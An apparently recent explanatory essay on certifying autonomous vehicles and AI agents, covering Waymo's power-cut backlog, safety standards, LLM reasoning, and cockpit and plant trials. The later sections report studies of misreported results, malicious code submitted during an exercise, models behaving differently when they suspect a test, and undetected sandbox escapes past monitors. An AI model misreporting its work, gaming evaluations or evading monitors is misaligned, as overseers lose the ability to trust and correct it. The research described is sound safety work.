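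As a precaution, a car at some junctions would ask a person at a remote centre to confirm its choice before it moved. With so many traffic lights out at once, these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

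A backlog like this builds quickly. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait at its junction for five minutes. The same staff could easily handle 15 requests a minute.

The rules covered each junction taken separately, and the remote staff were a reasonable backstop when one car's software was uncertain how to proceed. The plan failed because this happened to every car at the same time. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

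On the freeway, remote help has the opposite weakness, because a car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has nothing to prompt a request for help. Remote staff can deal with situations the car flags as uncertain, as long as these don't all come at once, but they are much less use when it misreads a situation with high confidence. Waymo has since updated its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should help in the next one, but engineers again devised the remedy after the event.

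### Rare events inside a good average

Waymo's safety figures don't reflect the closed lanes or the power cut, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and blocking a junction doesn't count as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's broader complaint that such safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

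Even crashes in novel situations have little effect on the average. Suppose a novel situation arises once every million miles and the car injures somebody in one case out of ten. These cases would account for 0.1 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that handled every novel situation perfectly but was slightly worse in ordinary traffic could have the same total. If the car instead injured somebody in half of its novel situations, the total would rise to about 1.07, still more than 70 per cent below the human rate.

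The average does limit how much harm surprises can have done so far. With about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, we can be 95 per cent confident that the underlying rate is below about one in 35 million miles, including crashes in situations that no engineer had listed. That is good news for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average driver on the same city streets, whether or not the car can reason about anything new. The car may cope badly with surprises and still be the safer choice, because surprises are rarer than drunk or distracted drivers.

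An authority has a harder decision, because it must consider what could happen to the whole fleet. Millions of miles driven by separate cars test ordinary junctions millions of times, but a citywide power cut is close to a single test, however many cars are caught in it. An earthquake or a faulty software update might not be in the record at all. Before flight 1549, an authority could have collected many thousands of hours of safe flying without learning what the aircraft and crew would do without engine power over a city.

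Waymo uses a safety case, which combines evidence and argument about the risks, to decide whether to release new software. It describes its crash record as retrospective and doesn't claim that the record settles whether the cars are safe enough. This puts it closer to the certifiers of aircraft software than readers might think from its headline figures.

### The British and United Nations standards

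British law compares self-driving vehicles with a better driver than Waymo's benchmark does. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a car that drove into closed lanes could fail the test without hitting anyone.

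United Nations Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, concentrates on "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, which the system must not cause. For some common dangers, such as another car cutting in, the regulation describes a model of a competent and careful driver, including how long that driver takes to brake. Examiners can compare the system with this model on a test track. The regulation also requires freedom from unreasonable risk and has authorities audit the manufacturer's safety work, but these broader requirements are harder to turn into a test.

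An examiner applying the UN collision rule can excuse a crash that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The British comparison with a careful and competent driver has no such exception, because people expect that driver to cope with at least some surprises. This makes the British standard stricter, but also harder to check. Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone, and no number of ordinary miles would show how they compare with a machine in a situation that neither has met.

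UN negotiators have since worked on a wider regulation for automated driving, based on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of how it manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service. Britain's Act also provides for the government to monitor vehicles after authorising them. In both systems, authorities would keep learning how a vehicle behaves after approving it. That is useful only if they can restrict the vehicle quickly, as California did six days after the three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

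## Do machines now show knowledge-based behaviour?

Van Paassen and colleagues judged in 2024 that the automation they considered had no real equivalent of the knowledge level, and Cummings had reached a similar view of computers ten years earlier. Neither judgement holds for the AI systems of late 2026. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can also operate software and other tools, now work out how to do tasks nobody gave them a rule for. It is much less clear how reliably they do this, or whether they could do it in a cockpit or a control room.

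### Rasmussen's criteria

A person working at the knowledge level has no rule to follow, and so needs an explicit goal, a mental model and a way of testing plans. The goal is the easiest of these for a language model, because the user supplies it.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, gives a good example of knowledge-based behaviour. The reviewer had a USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and asked the model to turn it into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model studied the keyboard's existing software, worked out from it how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games, succeeding on the first try.

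A single example cannot rule out that the model was applying a rule learned from many similar devices in its training data. Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles are better evidence. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small interactive games without explaining the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9 per cent. On 96 per cent of the levels, the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline.

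By Rasmussen's criteria, this is knowledge-based behaviour. But a player can learn a game by making bad moves without harm, while an operator who opens the wrong valve to see what happens may wreck the plant. Operators mostly have to predict the effects of their actions, so how well they plan depends on how accurate their model of the system is.

### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could reconstruct how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. This holds even though nobody can look inside a language model and find a diagram of a power station.

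In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button starts a pump on 70 per cent of presses, and only the agent has had a chance to learn this. Someone asks it to commit to one of two outcomes: the pump starts at most 20 times in 50 presses, or it starts more often than that. A competent agent picks the second. As the number in the question rises from 20, the agent's choice switches at about 35, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every action and state gives a complete model, with an error of at most

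√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an agent that handles 50 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, a probability of one half can be recovered to within about 0.11. The error bound shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer sequences. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only has to get the next step right needs no model. This fits Rasmussen's levels fairly well, since a controller with such a narrow job can manage with rules.

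The theorem is weakest for rare failures, where a certifier most needs it. If a relief valve sticks open once in 1,000 uses, the permitted error for the same agent is about 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability. The agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while assuming the valve never sticks.

The assumptions also exclude much of what makes accidents hard to handle. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not. The probabilities never change, so a new leak has to be part of a state the agent can already see. Every state can be reached from every other, but a reactor with a melted core cannot return to its earlier state. An unforeseen fault changes the environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the old one.

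They add that the theorem shows a model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In their experiment, with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. So a machine can contain good information about its surroundings and still act badly.

### Open-ended work

The most impressive successes are in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. No known procedure led to a proof. Games show how fast the abilities are improving. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty in six months.

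Ordinary office work has proved harder in some ways. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. No model met the standard on any task in the round described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

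In an earlier round, the two leading models each met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how, in that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The operator who recalibrates a flowmeter when there is a real leak makes the opposite mistake. Both have to work out whether an abnormal result comes from the system or from the way it was measured.

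Agents are also weak at changing course. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When their own reviews found problems, the agents added caveats to the results. The experiment had only two runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports little evidence that models learn from repeated attempts at a complicated board game, but that finding is from July, and such results go out of date quickly.

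Uneven performance may matter more to a certifying authority than average performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A human engineer who can do one of these jobs very well can probably do another passably. Examiners routinely rely on that kind of inference when they test people, but it would mislead them if they applied it to these agents.

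### Cockpits, process plants and control rooms

The most thorough cockpit trial so far is a simulation of emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the job of the pilot who watches the instruments and operates the systems while a colleague flies. The models could read gauges and set switches, and the simulated aircraft responded. In one task, the engine had stopped in flight and the model had to restart it. Each model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times. An attempt succeeded only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety constraint.

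| Result | Best model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| Tasks completed in all three attempts | 53.4% | 2.7% |
| Attempts with no safety violation | 97.3% | 79.9% |

Two thirds of the failed attempts achieved the essential outcome, such as a running engine, but left some other required item undone. Models also omitted steps they had completed in another attempt at the same task. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from the models.

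Yuan and colleagues derived the goals and constraints from the manufacturers' handbooks but didn't give the models the handbook or a checklist. The trial isn't a clear test of reasoning, because a model did well if it reproduced a procedure, whether by working it out or by remembering it. The models justified some wrong actions with reasons that were plausible for aircraft in general but conflicted with the handbook for the specific aircraft. A pilot would have had the checklist, and a model could be given it too. The trial therefore shows that general knowledge is a poor substitute for the right procedure, but gives less evidence about how models handle emergencies that have no procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol was also no longer OpenAI's best model by November.

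Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a system for process plants that is much closer to Rasmussen's description. In *From Detection to Action*, they simulated faults in a mixing unit and a stirred-tank chemical reactor. When the system detects a fault, a language model looks up how the affected parts are connected and proposes a way to recover. A simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, predicts the proposal's effects. Fixed checks compare the prediction with the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If the proposal fails, the model gets the reasons and tries again, and if time runs out, a conventional safety system takes over.

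The system had an explicit goal, a model of the plant and a plan tested in advance. Even GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small language models that were already rather old, found valid recovery actions fast enough for these processes. However, engineers built the digital twin and the store of plant knowledge, so the knowledge-based behaviour belongs more to the whole system than to the language model. The researchers also chose the faults. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with an external check on every proposal before it is carried out.

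Nuclear researchers have been more cautious. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental rig on which operators can ask a language model whether it is safe to raise the power. The model answers from live sensor readings. *NuHF Claw* (2026) warns against moving unconstrained agents into nuclear control rooms, because most are designed to complete tasks and not to contain risk. It proposes that agents support operators who are following procedures, within set limits on risk.

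### Approving the result instead of the reasoning

A mathematical proof can be certified without knowing how its author found it, whether by reasoning or by repeated guessing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Few people could have read the first version, but to certify it they only had to check that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, and trust the checker.

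An authority could treat some engineering work the same way. If a machine proposes a flight route, software can check the route against fuel, terrain and closed airspace before take-off, and discard it if it fails any check.

This is rarely possible when controlling a running process, because the right action depends on a state that nobody fully knows. Suppose a tank is losing 10 litres a minute through its normal outlet and another 4 through a leak that no sensor covers. A language model proposes an inflow of 10 litres a minute. The engineers' digital twin doesn't include the leak, so it predicts a steady level and the proposal passes every check. Ten minutes later the tank holds 40 litres less than predicted.

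The system can still detect that something is wrong by comparing the prediction with the real level over the following minutes. That works for a slow leak from a large tank. It helps much less when the first wrong action does the damage, as it might have on flight 1549, where the captain could choose a landing place only once. In such cases the authority has to approve whatever produces the decisions, and needs evidence of how it behaves.

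### Stating a risk and acting against it

Examiners ask human candidates what they would do, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that a machine's answers to such questions can be a very poor guide to what it does.

Researchers tested language models on 328 risky situations, each presented in three forms. Given a short description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, the models identified the risk over 98 per cent of the time. Given the full record of the agent's actions, they identified it in 78 per cent of cases on average. When the models had to continue the task from just before the risky step, no model acted safely in more than 26 per cent of cases, and the worst did so in about 5 per cent.

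The last figures make the models look more dangerous than they were in everyday use, because Tang and colleagues selected situations in which an agent had already done something risky. That selection is a less likely explanation for the gap between the three tests, since all three used the same situations. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller in more capable models.

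When a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it, the average share of safe continuations across eight models rose from 14 to 69 per cent. A simple instruction to be careful also helped, but less.

Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the same test on current ones, but the problem persists. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to an incident in the institute's own testing. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security exercise. When the model was asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested,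 which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

### Models that suspect a test

Candidates for a pilot's licence know that they are in a simulator, and examiners allow for this using their rough knowledge of how people behave when watched. Nobody yet knows enough about how language models behave when watched to make the same allowance. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour.

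Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of six models that compared a test of whether they heed warnings with similar situations in real programming work. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test runs and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, warns of the opposite pattern, in which a model capable of deception could look harmless to its examiners because it behaves well in the test and badly afterwards.

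Whether a model heeded the warning depended heavily on what it believed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings did so 61 per cent of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text heeded the warning only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they took it for such an instruction. The match between test and real cases was approximate, but the result suggests that correcting test scores by a fixed amount would be difficult, because the error can go either way.

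The usual alternative is to watch the machine at work, but that is also getting harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from the AISI report. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads what a model writes down may therefore now miss much of the model's reasoning. In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

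The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so about one in six of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### The case for ordinary engineering

An engineer could see these as familiar problems. Every sensor behaves a little differently on the test bench, and every component fails sometimes. Designers deal with this without considering intent. They measure the flow through a valve, add a second valve and limit the damage if both stick. Much of the evidence supports this approach. Tang and colleagues closed most of the gap between knowing and acting with an independent check, and Vyas and colleagues checked every proposal before it reached the plant.

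Tests can also become more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the models in the study could reliably tell from real use. OpenAI uses a mixture of methods that an aviation authority would find quite normal. It combines fixed tests, observation of models at work, and other AI agents that search for bad behaviour, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

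Unlike a valve, a model can get better at recognising tests when its maker improves it. OpenAI reports that each generation of models detects tests more easily, and that surroundings which seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. An authority therefore couldn't assume that Souly's result from April 2026 still held for a model released in December. Someone would have to check again for every new model whether the test is realistic. The only way to do that is to look for signs that the model suspects a test, which it may not write down. Apollo Research wants examiners to have access to the model's internals for this reason.

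How much this difficulty matters depends on what the authority relies on. A monitor that measures the water level in a tank works the same way whatever the language model infers, so the difficulty matters little for a machine confined by physical limits that engineers can state and measure. It is much more serious for a licence based on examination results, because those results are then most of the evidence.
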